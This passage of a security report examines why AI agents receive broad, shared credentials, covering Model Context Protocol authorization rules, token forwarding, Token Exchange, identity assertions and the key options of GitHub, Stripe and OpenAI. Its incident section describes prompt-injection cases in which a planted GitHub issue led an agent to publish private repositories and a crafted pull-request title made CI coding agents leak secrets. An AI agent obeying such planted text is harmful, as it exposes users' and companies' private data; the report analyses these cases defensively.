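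VentureBeat also compared security incidents at organisations with and without sharing. Of the 74 with some sharing, 47 (63.5%) had an incident or near-miss in the past year, compared with 9 of the 22 (40.9%) without any. VentureBeat writes that the 23-point gap "suggests significance", but acknowledges that it doesn't prove causation. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from just below zero to about 46 points, so the data are just about compatible with no difference. Most of the events were probably near-misses, since these were twice as common as confirmed incidents across the whole survey. Organisations with more agents may also have both more sharing and more incidents. The result is consistent with sharing being harmful, but is weak evidence for it.

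### Three incidents

Individual cases are better for showing what a credential contributed to the damage. The useful test is to ask what would have changed in the same attack if the credential had granted less access.

In the GitHub case from 2025, a planted issue led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. The broad token determined which repositories the agent could read, but it doesn't explain why the model followed a stranger's instructions or why private data could go into a public pull request without anyone's approval. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent would have followed the same instructions but found nothing private to publish. If its work had also required one private repository, that repository would still have been at risk. The case involved a broad credential but no sharing between agents. Ganesan's source is the security company Invariant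 Labs, which also publishes proof-of-concept attacks, so the case may be better evidence of what an attacker could do than of a real theft.

According to Ganesan, in a 2026 case known as Comment and Control, a crafted pull-request title took control of several coding agents, which then leaked the repository's secrets back through the code host. The agents ran in continuous integration, the automated system that builds and checks software when someone proposes a change. Ganesan says the leak happened because the agents' environment contained the secrets and the agents treated untrusted text as instructions.

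The first cause was that the agents could reach the credentials at all. An agent that reviews a pull request rarely needs the credentials that the same system uses to release software. If the agents hadn't had access to them, the pull request's title could still have hijacked the agents, but they would have had nothing to leak. Giving the credentials narrower permissions would have made the leak less harmful but wouldn't have prevented it.

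The third case involves an OAuth token, which people often recommend as the safer alternative to a fixed key. In 2026 the web hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began with an outside AI tool. According to Akeyless' *2026 AI Agent Identity Security Survey*, an employee had adopted the tool, and an infostealer (malware that collects passwords and tokens) later compromised the company that made it. A trusted OAuth token with too many permissions then gave attackers a way into Vercel's internal systems and customers' environments.

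A narrower token wouldn't have prevented the malware infection, which happened at another company, but it would have limited where the attackers could go afterwards. The size of that effect is harder to judge because attackers who get into one internal system often find more credentials there. Akeyless, which sells software for managing secrets, doesn't separate the access the token gave from what the attackers may have found once inside.

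## Why protocols and token formats do not carry narrower authority

OAuth can express narrow permissions, although the token in the Vercel case permitted too much. A token can be limited to a single service and a few scopes, and it can expire within the hour. The Model Context Protocol uses these features between the agent and the tool server, but it mostly lets the developer choose which credential the tool server uses with the outside service.

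### The protocol's rules and their history

The July 2026 edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* starts from three rules:

- Authorization is optional.
- Servers that support it and communicate over HTTP should follow the OAuth procedure in the document.
- Stdio servers should not follow that procedure, and should take their credentials from the environment.

In technical standards, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, while "must" doesn't. A remote server that lets anyone connect therefore complies with the protocol, as does a local server that receives the company's full Stripe key at launch. The stdio rule is reasonable because the host application already controls the process and a login between them would add little, but the rule doesn't limit what the key can do at Stripe.

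All three rules appeared in the same words in the March 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*. The later changes mostly concern servers that use OAuth:

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Sets out the OAuth procedure; a tool server can issue its own tokens |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers issue the tokens; each token is for one tool server, which must check this and must not forward the token |
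| November 2025 | Servers can send users to a web page to log in or enter a secret; clients can request more scopes as they need them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server a response came from, if the response names one |

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol made the biggest difference. Tool servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in (Parecki, 2025), and clients had to start naming the server each token was for. According to the protocol's list of changes, this requirement prevents malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

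The July 2026 changes to the Model Context Protocol mainly protect the login. For example, a client must not reuse the credentials it received from one authorization server with another. None of the listed changes limits what a tool server's own credential permits at an outside service.

Developers don't always follow even the mandatory rules. WorkOS, which sells login software, wrote in a guide to the current revision that many developers still skip two steps required since June 2025, naming the server when requesting a token and checking the token's audience. WorkOS doesn't give a count.

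### One request and two credentials

Suppose the example company's hosted payment server follows all the rules, and Dana from sales connects her agent for the first time.

1. The client in Dana's host application sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply includes the location of its login details and usually the scopes the client needs.
2. The client looks up which authorization server the payment server trusts, and opens that server's login page in Dana's browser. Its request names the payment server as the place where it will use the token.
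3. Dana logs in and approves the request, and the client receives an access token.
4. The client attaches the token to every tool call.
5. The payment server checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired, names this server as its audience and includes the necessary scope.
6. The payment server requests the invoices from Stripe.

In simplified form, Dana's token might contain this:

```json
{
  "issuer": "company login",
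  "subject": "dana",
  "audience": "payment tool server",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "expires": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z"
}
```

This credential is suitably narrow, but Stripe won't accept it in step 6 because Stripe didn't issue it and isn't its intended audience. If the client had sent a token made for Stripe instead, the payment server would have had to reject it in step 5.

A token can sometimes list more than one audience, which would get around this problem, but the Model Context Protocol also forbids the server from forwarding any token it received from the client. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for the outside service, issued by that service's own authorization server.

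The payment server therefore needs a second credential, and the limits on Dana's token don't apply to the server's calls to Stripe. If the second credential is the company's secret key, the server can do anything at Stripe, even while handling a request from someone who may only read invoices. Only the server's code, such as the `may_refund` check described earlier, can restrict Dana's agent to her permissions.

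*URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) acknowledges that the protocol's authorization rules cover the client's access to the tool server, but not the tool server's access to third-party services.

### Why a static key complies with the rules

Barbettini and Dawson's proposal became part of the protocol in November 2025. It introduced URL elicitation, the link-based method that GitHub's server now uses for login. The user interacts directly with the server or the outside service in a browser, so the credential never passes through the client or the model's conversation.

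The link can lead to an OAuth login or to a page where the user types in an API key, which the server stores and uses for later requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) uses an API key as its example of sensitive information that a server might request this way.

A server's operator can also put a Stripe key in the server's environment without involving the user. This is not token forwarding, because the key never came from the client. Under the rules, a server "may" act as an OAuth client to the outside service, but it doesn't have to.

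The static key is also much less work. A developer who chooses OAuth for the second step has to build a login page, store each user's tokens and keep them up to date. There are also at least two attacks to prevent:

- Alice starts a login and sends the link to Bob, who thinks he is connecting his own account. If the tool server doesn't check who opened the link, it stores Bob's tokens under Alice's name, and her agent can use his account.
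- A tool server may use one fixed registration with the outside service for all its clients. After Dana approves it once, the outside service may remember this and skip the approval screen next time. An attacker can then register a malicious client with the tool server, get Dana to click a link, and gain access without her approval. To prevent this, the tool server has to ask Dana separately about each client.

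A developer who pastes a key into an environment variable avoids both problems, along with the whole login.

URL elicitation also requires support from the host application. A server must not send a URL elicitation request to a client that hasn't declared support for it, and it must not ask any client for secrets through an ordinary form. If the client doesn't support URL elicitation, a key that the operator configured in advance still works.

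Even a developer who does all this work can end up with a broad token. Barbettini and Dawson's example of a GitHub login requests the `repo` scope, the same broad permission that GitHub lists first for personal access tokens.

### Tokens that grow

The token between the client and the tool server can also be broader than necessary. If the server's first reply doesn't specify any scopes, the client should request all the scopes the server advertises. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a general-purpose client usually lacks the domain knowledge to choose among them. The server is supposed to advertise only the minimum scopes for basic use, but the same document lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

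When an agent needs a permission its token doesn't include, the client should, under the July 2026 rules, request a new token with the new scope plus all the scopes it requested before. This saves the user from approving the same permissions repeatedly, but it also means that an agent that issues one refund in March may still have permission to issue refunds in June.

The rules define roles for the client, the tool server and the authorization server, but not for a subagent. If the coordinator and the invoice checker run in the same host and use the same client, both can use that client's token. When the coordinator gets permission to issue refunds, the invoice checker gets it too, unless the host keeps the two apart.

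### The dispute over forwarding tokens

It would be simpler if the tool server could just forward the user's token to the outside service. The protocol calls this "token passthrough" and forbids it. *Security Best Practices* gives these reasons:

- **Controls:** Tool servers and outside services may limit request rates, check requests or monitor traffic in ways that depend on a token's audience. A client that can use the same token directly at the outside service can bypass these controls.
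- **Records:** The tool server may not be able to read a token that someone else issued, so it can't tell its clients apart. The outside service's log may attribute requests to someone other than the tool server that sent them. Both make it harder to investigate an incident. If the tool server doesn't check the token's contents, a thief can also use the server to extract data with a stolen token.
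- **Trust:** An outside service may trust certain callers because of assumptions about where they are and how they behave, and forwarding can break those assumptions. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one can use it at the others.
- **Future changes:** A server that only forwards requests today may need its own controls later. These are easier to add if it has used separate tokens from the start.

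The document adds that the outside service may become a confused deputy if it treats the token as the tool server's own or assumes the tool server has already checked it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) gave at least the first two reasons when it introduced the ban in June 2025.

Peter Wilson, writing as peteski22, argued against the ban in *MCP's Identity Crisis* in November 2025. He proposed that a tool server check a token's issuer, audience and expiry date and then forward it. He called this standard practice in API gateways, which check requests before they reach a service, and cited products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He also proposed adding an optional field to the protocol, `upstream_identity`, in which a client could send a credential for the outside service with each request.

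Wilson blamed the ban for the spread of static keys. Without a standard way to pass on a user's identity, he argued, developers choose the simplest thing that works, which is one fixed credential for each running server. He cited the set-up instructions for the Grafana, GitHub and Stripe servers. He also objected to URL elicitation because scheduled jobs can't open a browser and many corporate networks block outside login pages. Every tool server would also need its own system for storing and refreshing tokens, although the protocol is meant to make servers "extremely easy to build".

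But Wilson's examples don't support his explanation for static keys. All three servers receive a key at launch, and the protocol's guidance since March 2025, three months before the ban, had been for stdio servers to take credentials from the environment. Trail of Bits found plain-text keys with official servers in April 2025, and Skverer traced the practice to the protocol's first example servers. The ban may have helped static keys stay in use on hosted servers, where forwarding would otherwise be the easy option, but it didn't start the practice. Wilson is also wrong that the official servers depart from the protocol's guidance by using static keys, because the rules allow them.

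The comparison with API gateways works best inside one company. A gateway usually belongs to whoever runs the service behind it, so the same company decides which tokens both will accept. If the example company put a tool server in front of its own customer database, forwarding a checked token could be sensible. But other people also write payment servers that call Stripe, and Stripe doesn't decide which tokens those servers accept.

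Wilson also asks why people who trust a tool server with confidential data shouldn't trust it with tokens. One answer is that a tool call gives the server only the data that call returns, while a bearer token lets the server make other calls until the token expires. If Dana asks for one invoice and her forwarded token covers everything she can do, the server could read every invoice she can read. Even if the server checked the token carefully, Dana's full credential would still have been passed downstream.

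The protocol's reasons for the ban make most sense when the alternative is a separate token for each user. But many developers choose a static key instead, and forwarding compares much better with that:

| | Forwarded user token | Separate token for each user | One static key for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool server can do at the outside service | Everything the user's token permits | What the user approved for this server | Everything the key permits, for any user |
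| How long its access lasts | Until the token expires | Until the token expires, or longer with a refresh token | Until someone cancels the key |
| What the outside service can log | The user, but perhaps not the tool server | The user and the tool server | The shared account |
| Logins at the outside service | None by the tool server | One per user | None |

A forwarded token is generally worse than a separate one, but it could easily be better than a static key that covers the whole company and never expires. The concern about records used to justify the ban applies at least as much to the static key.

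Some of Wilson's practical objections also hold up. A scheduled job can often run without a browser if someone logs in once during set-up and the tool server keeps a refresh token. This doesn't work if the network blocks the login page or the job acts for users who have never logged in.

As a compromise, the client could obtain a new token made specifically for the outside service and give it to the tool server. Barbettini and Dawson rejected this because the tool server would still be passing on a token from the client, which the protocol forbids for the security reasons above. Some of those reasons are weaker here, because the client could request a narrow token for the task and the outside service would know that it was meant for use through a tool server. The tool server could still keep and misuse the token. Wilson notes that Dawson had once proposed letting clients pass user tokens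 along with tool calls, which Wilson considers exactly what companies need.

Lifting the ban wouldn't by itself make credentials narrower. Wilson's field could carry a GitHub token for one repository, a token for every repository its owner can reach, or even a username and password.

### What Token Exchange records

OAuth has had an alternative to forwarding since 2020. Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard also known as RFC 8693, a program sends an authorization server the token it has and requests a different one. The new token can have another audience and a smaller scope. Suppose the company runs its own invoice service instead of using Stripe. The payment server's request might then look like this, in simplified form:

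```
request:          token exchange
subject token:    <Dana's token>
actor token:      <the payment server's own token>
audience:         invoice service
scope:            invoices:read
```

The authorization server could reply with a token that contains this:

```json
{
  "subject": "dana",
  "audience": "invoice service",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": {
    "subject": "payment tool server",
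    "act": { "subject": "invoice checker" }
  }
}
```

The `act` entry names the program currently acting for Dana. The entry inside it names the program that acted before, so the token records that the invoice checker passed the job to the payment server. The invoice service could copy all this into its log, which would solve much of the problem of logs that name only a shared account.

Under Token Exchange, the authorization server decides whether to allow an exchange and what scope the new token gets. The standard recommends limiting the scope to reduce the potential for abuse but doesn't require it, so a new token as broad as the old one would still comply. The authorization server can also leave out the `act` entry, in which case the invoice service can't distinguish the payment server's requests from Dana's own.

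Even a complete record doesn't limit access on its own. Under the standard, a service may consider the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request, but it must treat earlier actors as information only. The invoice service therefore shouldn't refuse a refund just because the invoice checker appears in the chain. The authorization server has to account for the invoice checker's job when it sets the new token's scope.

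This is fairly easy inside one company, where every service can trust the same authorization server. That server could also create a token that names Stripe as its audience, but Stripe, an outside company, would have no reason to accept it. The two companies would first have to agree on which issuer Stripe trusts, how Stripe checks its signatures, which Stripe account "dana" refers to and what the issuer may authorise. RFC 8693 defines the request and the reply, but leaves the parties to agree on these terms themselves.

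### Identity assertions between companies

A newer format addresses part of the trust problem. Many companies already use an identity provider, such as Okta, to log employees in to all their work software. *ID JWT Authz Grant* (Parecki, 2026) describes how this provider could also manage connections between two applications. The draft combines Token Exchange with an existing standard for presenting signed statements to an authorization server.

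The signed statement is called an identity assertion grant, or ID-JAG. WorkOS describes it as a short-lived statement that a particular user at a particular company may let a particular client reach one server, with certain scopes. If the example company used it for the hosted payment server, Dana's login would work like this:

1. Dana logs in to her host application through the company's identity provider, as she does every morning.
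2. The client asks the identity provider for an ID-JAG for the payment server.
3. The provider checks the company's policy and, if Dana may use the server, signs the statement.
4. The client sends the statement to the payment server's authorization server, which checks it and returns an access token.

Dana doesn't see a login page for the payment server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an administrator can approve the connection centrally and choose how scopes are assigned. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed this approach as an extension to the Model Context Protocol, and it is now the protocol's enterprise authorization extension.

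The extension is stable, although WorkOS noted that the May 2026 version of the underlying draft was not yet a finished internet standard. Anthropic first offered the feature as a beta with a waitlist. WorkOS later reported that it was generally available in Claude, with connectors for Slack, Notion, Figma and several other services. Okta was the only identity provider that worked with Claude at launch. VS Code added support in June 2026.

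All authorization extensions are still optional, and this one needs several companies to support it. The Model Context Protocol's interest group for the extension says it is only valuable if the identity provider, the client and the tool server's authorization server all work together. The group exists partly to find out which combinations work.

Central control is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee narrow access. InfoQ (2026) describes a set-up in which users inherit access to the servers their organisation has approved. If an administrator approves broad scopes, every employee gets them without having to approve them individually. The Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* explains that the assertion covers a user, a client and a server. It doesn't distinguish the invoice checker from the coordinator if they share a client.

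The extension also covers only the connection from the client to the tool server. This may be nearly enough when a company such as Slack runs a tool server for its own service, because it controls both the server and the service. But the example company's payment server would still need a credential for Stripe.

Parecki's draft isn't limited to the Model Context Protocol, so in principle the payment server could present its own ID-JAG to Stripe and receive a token for Dana. Stripe would first have to support the format and trust the company's identity provider.

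### Credentials between agents

Agent2Agent, Google's 2025 protocol for communication between agents, has a similar gap. In its original design, each agent publishes a description of itself that lists the login methods it accepts, such as API keys or OAuth. A calling agent gets a suitable credential outside the protocol and attaches it to its requests. If the receiving agent needs another credential during a task, perhaps for an outside service, it can report that the task requires authorization and wait.

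Agent2Agent gives agents a standard way to ask for credentials, but not to limit what those credentials allow. If the coordinator and the invoice checker ran as separate services, they could follow the protocol correctly and still use the company's full Stripe key.

### Missing formats and unused ones

Several of the necessary formats already exist. OAuth tokens can name a single audience, Token Exchange can record a chain of actors, and identity assertions can carry a company's decision to another company's authorization server. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, let a holder add restrictions to a token without contacting its issuer.

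Adoption is the larger problem for these. The July 2026 authorization rules don't list Token Exchange among the standards they build on. A developer can still use it behind a tool server, but can't assume that anyone else's authorization server supports it.

The protocol also has no standard role for a subagent with less authority than its parent, and it doesn't require any link between the scopes in a user's token and the credential that the tool server uses at the outside service. Each service invents its own scope names, so a general-purpose client can't easily translate "check this week's invoices" into the right scope at Stripe or any other payment company. A better token format wouldn't solve this, because someone still has to decide which permissions the task requires.

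In the simplest case, the engineer doesn't need a new token format. One of Stripe's restricted keys would be enough, and the protocol's rules allow it. She would need something more only if different users or subagents needed different permissions through the same server.

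## Why service APIs and developer effort favour one broad key

A framework can't give an agent a narrower credential than the outside service offers. Suppose the code reader only needs to read one private repository, but every suitable key from the code host also permits writing. The framework and the tool server then have no read-only key to pass on.

Many services now offer narrow keys, so this explains only some of the broad ones. The rest probably have more to do with how much work a narrow key takes and who has to do it.

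### What a key can express

The services' own documentation describes these limits on six credentials:

| Credential | Limited by action? | Limited by resource? | Expiry date | Can a program create one? | Can logs identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub classic token | Only through broad scopes | No | Optional | The owner creates it on a web page | Yes |
| GitHub fine-grained token | Yes | To chosen repositories | Optional | The owner creates it on a web page | Yes |
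| GitHub App token | Yes | To chosen repositories | Always one hour | Yes | Yes |
| Stripe restricted key | Yes | By type of data | Optional | Only apps that Stripe has approved | Yes |
| OpenAI API key | Yes | To one project | Optional | Yes, with an admin key | By ID, in usage reports |
| Anthropic API key | For some types, through the linked account's role | To one or more workspaces | Optional | No | Through its service account, if it has one |

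Stripe keys can be limited by type of data, so a key can be restricted to invoices, but not to this week's invoices or one customer's. Slack's bot tokens have a similar limitation, since the token in the example covers every channel the bot can access. The company could restrict the bot to one channel, but that would change the bot's access, not the token's scopes.

Investigators can tell agents apart in the logs only if each agent has its own key. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes log entries that each include the token's scopes and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the token. An investigator who has a stolen token can compute its hash and search for everything done with that token. OpenAI's usage and cost reports take a little more work. In the forum request *include API key name (or group_by=api_key_name) in the Usage & Costs API*, the developer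 MelvinO asked OpenAI to add key names so that users wouldn't have to look up each ID.

A team of agents would benefit most from letting a program create narrow credentials, because a coordinator may start subagents that nobody planned in advance. GitHub supports this for GitHub Apps, which are integrations that an organisation installs and that have their own identity. According to GitHub, the program does the following:

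1. It signs a short statement with the app's private key.
2. It looks up the ID of the organisation's installation.
3. It sends GitHub a request that can list the repositories and permissions it wants.

A program can request a token for a GitHub app without anyone opening a browser. The token lasts an hour and can't exceed what the organisation granted the app. The request can list which repositories and permissions the token should cover, but both lists are optional. A program that leaves them out gets a token for all the app's repositories with all its permissions.

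OpenAI also lets a program create a key with chosen scopes, but the program needs an admin key. If the coordinator created keys for its subagents this way, it would hold a more powerful credential than any it handed out. A separate program that the agents can't reach could create the keys more safely, but the company would have to build and run it.

Other services make this harder. Stripe's *Managed API keys* describes an early-access feature that lets approved apps create keys, and Stripe's review can take several days. With Anthropic's *Admin API*, a program can read, rename and deactivate keys but can't create them. Braintrust, a platform for testing AI applications, gives each new key all the permissions of the user who created it, according to its *Controlling API key permissions with permission groups and service accounts*. To give three agents different permissions there, a company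 would need three accounts.

### GitHub's classic and fine-grained tokens

GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens in 2022. GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) reports that millions of users had made tens of billions of API calls with them by their full release. These tokens are clearly better than classic tokens for an agent that reads code.

GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* lists the scopes that classic tokens also use. A token with no scopes can read only public information. To read private code, the engineer has to choose `repo`, which has no read-only version. It gives read and write access to all her repositories and lets the holder manage webhooks, collaborators and some of the organisation's resources. *Classic token*, a set-up guide for a security scanner, strongly discourages classic tokens, partly because the scanner would need write permission.

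With a fine-grained token, the engineer selects the one repository and sets "contents" to "read". GitHub supports links that open the form with the permissions and expiry date already filled in. A tool server's developer could put such a link in the set-up instructions, and users would only need to select the repository and check the settings.

There are still several reasons why the engineer might use a classic token.

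GitHub's fine-grained tokens don't work for some jobs. A token can't cover several organisations at once, for example, or read packages or results from GitHub's Checks system. Outside collaborators, such as contractors, can't use one on a company's repository. GitHub listed these gaps in 2025 and still lists them, although it calls them temporary.

**The narrow token may need approval.** By default, the owner of a GitHub organisation has to approve each fine-grained token that members create for its resources. Until then, the token can read only public resources. Classic tokens don't need approval, although the organisation can ban them. An engineer who isn't an owner might therefore have a broad classic token working within minutes, while the narrow one waits for an owner's approval. GitHub presumably added this step to give organisations more control, but where classic tokens are still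 allowed, it also gives developers a reason to use them.

**Other companies' tools may not accept a fine-grained token.** Review Board, a code review program, supported only classic tokens until *Support GitHub fine-grained PATs*, a change submitted in May 2026. Sourcegraph's *Batch Changes support for GitHub fine-grained access tokens (experimental)* describes support for fine-grained tokens in a tool that changes code across many repositories. Sourcegraph recommends it for customers who prohibit personal access tokens because of their wide permissions, but also avoid GitHub Apps because of their broad access to repositories. These customers want narrow access but depend on their tools to support it.

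GitHub also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens and suggests using a GitHub App for automation. The example team is far below that limit, but an engineer with dozens of agents could approach it.

### Stripe's secret and restricted keys

Stripe's permissions have fewer gaps. Every operation is available to restricted keys through at least one permission, according to Stripe's *API permissions reference*, and a restricted key works in existing code just as a secret key does. Stripe no longer recommends secret keys for new uses. A new restricted key starts with no permissions, so the engineer can grant it read access to invoices and nothing else.

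The hard part is finding out which permissions a program needs, especially if it already uses a secret key. Stripe recommends roughly this procedure:

1. Create a restricted key with no permissions in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing.
2. List the requests the program makes, using its code and the secret key's log, and work out the permission each one needs.
3. Run a test version with the new key, look for rejected requests, and add the missing permissions.
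4. Create a live key with the same permissions, and switch the program to it.
5. Cancel the secret key.

A missing permission stops the program, and Stripe's error message names the permission to add. An unnecessary permission causes no error, so the developer has to compare the key's permissions with its log to find it. A developer in a hurry may add permissions until everything works, much as fbricon proposed doing with Continue's environment variables.

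Logs are also a less reliable guide to required permissions for agents than for ordinary programs. Auth0's *AI Agent Identity for SaaS* points out that a traditional service always calls the same endpoints, while an agent chooses its calls as it works. If the coordinator issues refunds twice a year, a month of logs may not contain one. The company could remove the refund permission as unnecessary, causing the next refund to fail, or keep every permission just in case.

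This problem is much smaller when an agent has only a few narrow tools, because the engineer can work out the permissions from the tools. The invoice checker's only function reads invoices, so it needs one permission. If it had a general tool that could send any request to Stripe, she would have to guess which requests the model might send.

Other services give new keys broad access by default. A new OpenAI key has full permissions unless the user changes them, according to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*. A new OpenAI service account comes with a key that can read and write everything in its project, according to the company's *Managing projects in the API platform*.

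Creating a service account the ordinary way immediately produces a broad key, while getting a narrower account takes noticeably more work. OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* shows how to set up the narrower account with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from configuration files. The engineer defines an account, a role and a group, adds the account to the group, and links the group to the role. She then uses an admin key to create a key with chosen scopes, moves the new key to a secrets manager, and deletes the file it arrived in.

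### Pasting a key and setting up OAuth

To use a pasted key, the engineer creates it on the service's website, copies it into a configuration file and restarts the host application. OAuth's most common procedure for acting on behalf of a user, the authorization code grant, takes the developer of a tool server considerably longer:

1. Register an application with the service, which issues a public client ID and a client secret.
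2. Set up a redirect address, the web page to which the service will return the user's browser after login, and register it with the service.
3. Choose the scopes, and send the user to the service's login page with a link that includes them.
4. Wait for the user to log in and consent. The service then sends the browser to the redirect address with a one-time code.
5. Exchange the code and the client secret for an access token and often a refresh token.
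6. Store each user's tokens securely and separately.
7. Use the refresh token to get a new access token before the old one expires, and send the user back to the login page if this fails.

GitHub lets users grant fewer scopes than an application requests, or change the granted scopes later, so the application must handle a token that permits less than the developer expected. The developer also has to register separately with GitHub, Stripe and Slack, each of which has its own scopes and error messages.

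For the example company, the benefit of OAuth may seem small. The team works for one employer with one account at each service, so nobody needs to keep users apart. The tool server would still have to store a client secret and probably a refresh token, both long-lived. OAuth makes more sense for a tool server with hundreds of users, because each user gets a separate token that they can revoke without affecting anyone else.

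The service can also do most of this work once for everyone. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), from the login software company Okta, compares two tool servers for Atlassian's workplace products. Atlassian's own hosted server accepted only OAuth. Its users put an address in the configuration file and logged in through a browser, without copying any secret. An earlier community-built server accepted passwords, personal access tokens and OAuth, and its developers said they had put convenience ahead of security.

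If the community server found several kinds of credential in its settings file, it used the password first, then the token, and OAuth last. A user who set up OAuth but forgot to delete an old password would still be using the password.

The hosted servers were easier to use safely but didn't narrow access much. In those Winterford and colleagues examined in mid-2025, agents had the same access as the users who authorised them. An administrator couldn't let agents edit Atlassian's wiki pages while stopping them from changing its project tickets. To fix this, Winterford and colleagues recommended the identity assertion format, which their colleagues at Okta had helped write.

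Some services don't support OAuth at all, as Trail of Bits notes, so a tool server has to ask for a key. Winterford and colleagues looked at third-party plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to security products, and found that 75% supported API keys, 20% supported a username and password, and 5% supported OAuth. These percentages are round enough to come from as few as 20 plugins, with only one supporting OAuth, so the exact shares may not mean much. The researchers concluded that the vendors had mostly reused their products' existing login methods and weren't prepared to build new ones for a single AI tool. That seems plausible, but the researchers don't report hearing it from the vendors.

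### Jobs with nobody at a browser

Suppose the example team does its weekly check at six on Monday morning. The authorization code grant needs someone to log in and click "approve", and at that hour nobody is there. There are several ways around this:

| Method | When a person is needed | Long-lived secret the job keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization code with a refresh token | First login, and again if the refresh token stops working | Refresh token and usually a client secret |
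| Device code | As above, but the browser can be on another device | Refresh token, if the service issues one |
| Client credentials | Set-up only | Client secret |
| JWT bearer | Set-up only | None, if the platform supplies the signed statement |
| GitHub App token | Set-up only | The app's private key |

The first four are OAuth methods, although the refresh token is a separate grant that follows the first login. A device code helps when the job's machine has no browser, but a user still has to approve the request, which she can do on her phone. Winterford and colleagues describe a tool server from Auth0, which Okta owns, that uses device codes. The server selects no scopes by default, so the administrator has to choose them.

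The client credentials grant involves no user. The program sends its client secret and receives a token with the application's own permissions. This suits the weekly check well if the service supports it. But if the coordinator and the invoice checker use the same application, each can request a token with all of the application's permissions. To separate their permissions, the engineer would have to register an application for each, with its own secret.

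The JWT bearer grant can also remove the stored secret. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed statement in a standard format.) Many cloud platforms can vouch for the programs they run by signing a short-lived statement about them, and the program exchanges the statement for an access token. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how this works for programs that call Claude:

1. An administrator tells Anthropic which platform to trust.
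2. She creates a service account and a rule stating which of the platform's programs may use it.
3. When the program runs, it gets a signed statement from the platform and sends it to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic checks the signature and the rule, and returns a token that lasts an hour by default.

Anthropic provides a guided set-up and a software library that renews the token automatically. If the company ran its weekly check on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, the check could use Claude without a stored Anthropic key, as Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* explains. OpenAI offers a similar exchange. Stripe identifies its callers by API key, though, so the company would still have to manage a Stripe key.

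This method makes a stolen token less useful, but by default the token has the same permissions as an ordinary Anthropic API key for one workspace. The method can also fail in confusing ways. If an old API key remains in the environment, Anthropic's library uses that key instead of the new method. And because Anthropic normally accepts each signed statement only once, a program that resends one after an error will get another error.

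Some of this work disappears if the platform runs the agents itself. According to *GitHub removes PAT requirement for agentic workflows*, agents in GitHub's automated workflows now use tokens that GitHub issues for a single run, and have read-only permissions by default. Developers don't have to create a personal access token, so they are less tempted to create a broad one.

### Three keys or twelve

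Replacing a key also takes time. A company that replaces its keys every 90 days does so about four times a year. The example team has four agents and uses three services, so it could arrange its keys in three ways:

| Arrangement | Keys | New keys a year | Copies to update a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents share one key per service | 3 | About 12 | About 48 |
| Every agent has its own key for every service | 12 | About 48 | About 48 |
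| Each agent has only the key it needs | 3 | About 12 | About 12 |

The last column applies when each agent runs separately and keeps its own copy of its keys. When four agents share three keys, there are 12 copies, and the engineer must update each one four times a year. Sharing therefore saves her from creating 36 extra keys a year, but it doesn't reduce the copying. If all the agents run in one program with one copy of each key, sharing takes only about 12 updates a year.

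If creating and installing a key takes 15 minutes, the 12 new keys take three hours a year and the 48 take twelve hours. The nine extra hours matter, but the team's tasks require only three of the twelve narrow keys. With one narrow key per subagent, the company has as many keys to replace as with three shared ones, and a thief could do much less with any one of them.

Narrow keys add work when jobs overlap. If the company added a second agent that reads the repository, it would have four keys instead of three and would replace keys about 16 times a year instead of 12.

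The more tempting alternative is a key that never expires, which needs no replacements. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* lists the expiry options as never, 30, 60 or 90 days, or a custom date. At 30 days, the three shared keys would need about 36 replacements a year and the twelve separate ones about 144. The security scanner's set-up guide described the option of no expiry as the only benefit of a classic GitHub token. GitHub now allows fine-grained tokens without an expiry date too, unless the organisation forbids them.

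Automation can reduce the work of replacing keys, but services support it unevenly. Stripe can replace keys on a schedule, though the new key still has to reach the agent. Anthropic's Admin API can't create a replacement key, so someone has to create it on the website. Mistral AI offers automatic replacement only to customers on Enterprise plans, according to its *Admin API overview*. For OpenAI keys, the secrets manager Doppler can create a new service account and delete an old one at chosen intervals, but it needs an admin key that can change the organisation's settings.

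Doppler's documentation also states that OpenAI's service-account keys can't be limited to certain scopes, but OpenAI's own guide describes how to limit them. Doppler's documentation may be out of date. A developer who relied on it would have no reason to look for a narrower key.

### Who does the work and who bears the loss

The people who would have to do the extra work often don't lose money if a broad key leaks. In an August 2026 notice, Stripe reminded its customers that their agreements make them responsible for losses from a compromised key. Stripe argues that customers are best placed to protect their keys because they decide how to store, use and share them. That is partly fair, but a customer may depend on a tool server that somebody else wrote. The server's developer decides whether to ask users for a secret key or a restricted one, and usually loses nothing if a user's key is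 stolen.

The interests of a company and its engineers can also differ. Suppose a narrow key takes two extra hours to set up, which costs the company $200, and each year there is a 1% chance of a theft in which the narrow key would save $50,000. The expected saving is $500 a year, so the company should want the narrow key. But the engineer has to find the two hours, perhaps close to a deadline. In 99 years out of 100 nobody would notice any difference, and if a theft did happen, few managers would give the engineer credit for limiting the damage.

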